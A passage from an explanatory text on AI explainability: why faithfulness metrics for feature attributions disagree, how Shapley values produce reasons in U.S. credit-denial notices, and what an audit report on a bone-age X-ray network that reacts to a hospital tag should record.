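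Ablation did best in the controlled test, but that test used one simple model, and the ablation curves changed with how the researchers encoded categories. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows a similar problem with image metrics that delete or insert features: the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the missing features.

Another weakness of bottleneck distance in an audit is that it will probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates are poor, because it measures how similar explanations are.

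Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that metrics often disagree because they test different claims. They discuss three:

- *Infidelity*, which Decker and colleagues used to weight methods, measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the output when only the top features remain. Lower is better.
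- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the output when the top features disappear. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Hiding the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this output, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
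|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it scores worst on the other two metrics. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three features are present, but when only features 1 and 2 are present, the output is just 1.

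Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing metrics differ in the inputs they compare, what they count as a good result and how they combine the results. None of these metrics is miscalculated. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list doesn't specify which. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that users have to decide what the explanation is supposed to show and choose a metric on that basis.

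This explains the disagreement in the table, but probably not all of it in practice. When a metric ranks random numbers above integrated gradients, the cause is at least as likely to be a poor measurement as a different claim.

The auditor can state precisely that adding the hospital tag to a film shifts the network's prediction to pre-puberty. She can then test that claim on the network itself and no longer needs a metric to decide which heatmap to believe.

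### Explaining a credit denial

Sometimes the law requires the explanation itself. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how a purpose can narrow the choice of metric.

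They examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice. In the following example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the predicted risk on the log-odds scale, but neither adds anything alone.

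| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded her use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it. This conflicts with one purpose of the notices, which is to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

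Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If either a short history or high use of credit were enough to trigger the full penalty, an applicant with both would not reduce the penalty by improving only one, so both factors would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects. They are firmer about the reference profile, which they think should be close to the approval threshold because the notice has to explain where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a profile, but their illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

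The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons is less likely to act on forbidden ones. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The rules on what is forbidden can also change while the model stays the same. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral practice could be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and they must still send notices.

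### What an audit report should record

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, and the path or sampling scheme. It also covers the axioms the method satisfies, the number of samples and random seeds, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. The checklist is not an established standard. It was written for attributions in general, so an audit also needs to record its controls, its intervention tests and the methods that found nothing.

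The last of these is easy to leave out. Each extra method increases the risk of a false alarm, so a report that mentions only the method that raised the alarm makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. For the same reason, the auditor should test the suspicion on films she did not use to form it.

The table shows what the entries for the bone-age network might look like, again with invented results.

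| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version of the network; pre-puberty score before conversion to a probability |
| Methods run, in order | Feature visualization: no clear lettering. SmoothGrad: tag faint. KernelSHAP: tag ranked first. Guided backpropagation: tag bright, but equally bright with random weights |
| Settings | Noise level, patch boundaries, grey filler, number of samples, seeds; whether maps show signs |
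| Conflicts | SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP still disagreed about the tag after more samples; dimming the tag slightly had little effect, removing it had a large one |
| Controls for the toolset | 20 faulty and 20 clean networks: 5 missed, 5 flagged falsely by SmoothGrad or KernelSHAP |
| Tag added | 356 of 400 films switched to pre-puberty; 12 of 400 with a blank rectangle |
| Tag removed | 30 of 200 tagged films left pre-puberty; 4 of 200 when a patch covered an empty area |
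| Errors by group | Similar for boys and girls; higher for teenagers from the hospital that uses the tag |
| Not tested | Retraining without tags; other marks on the films |
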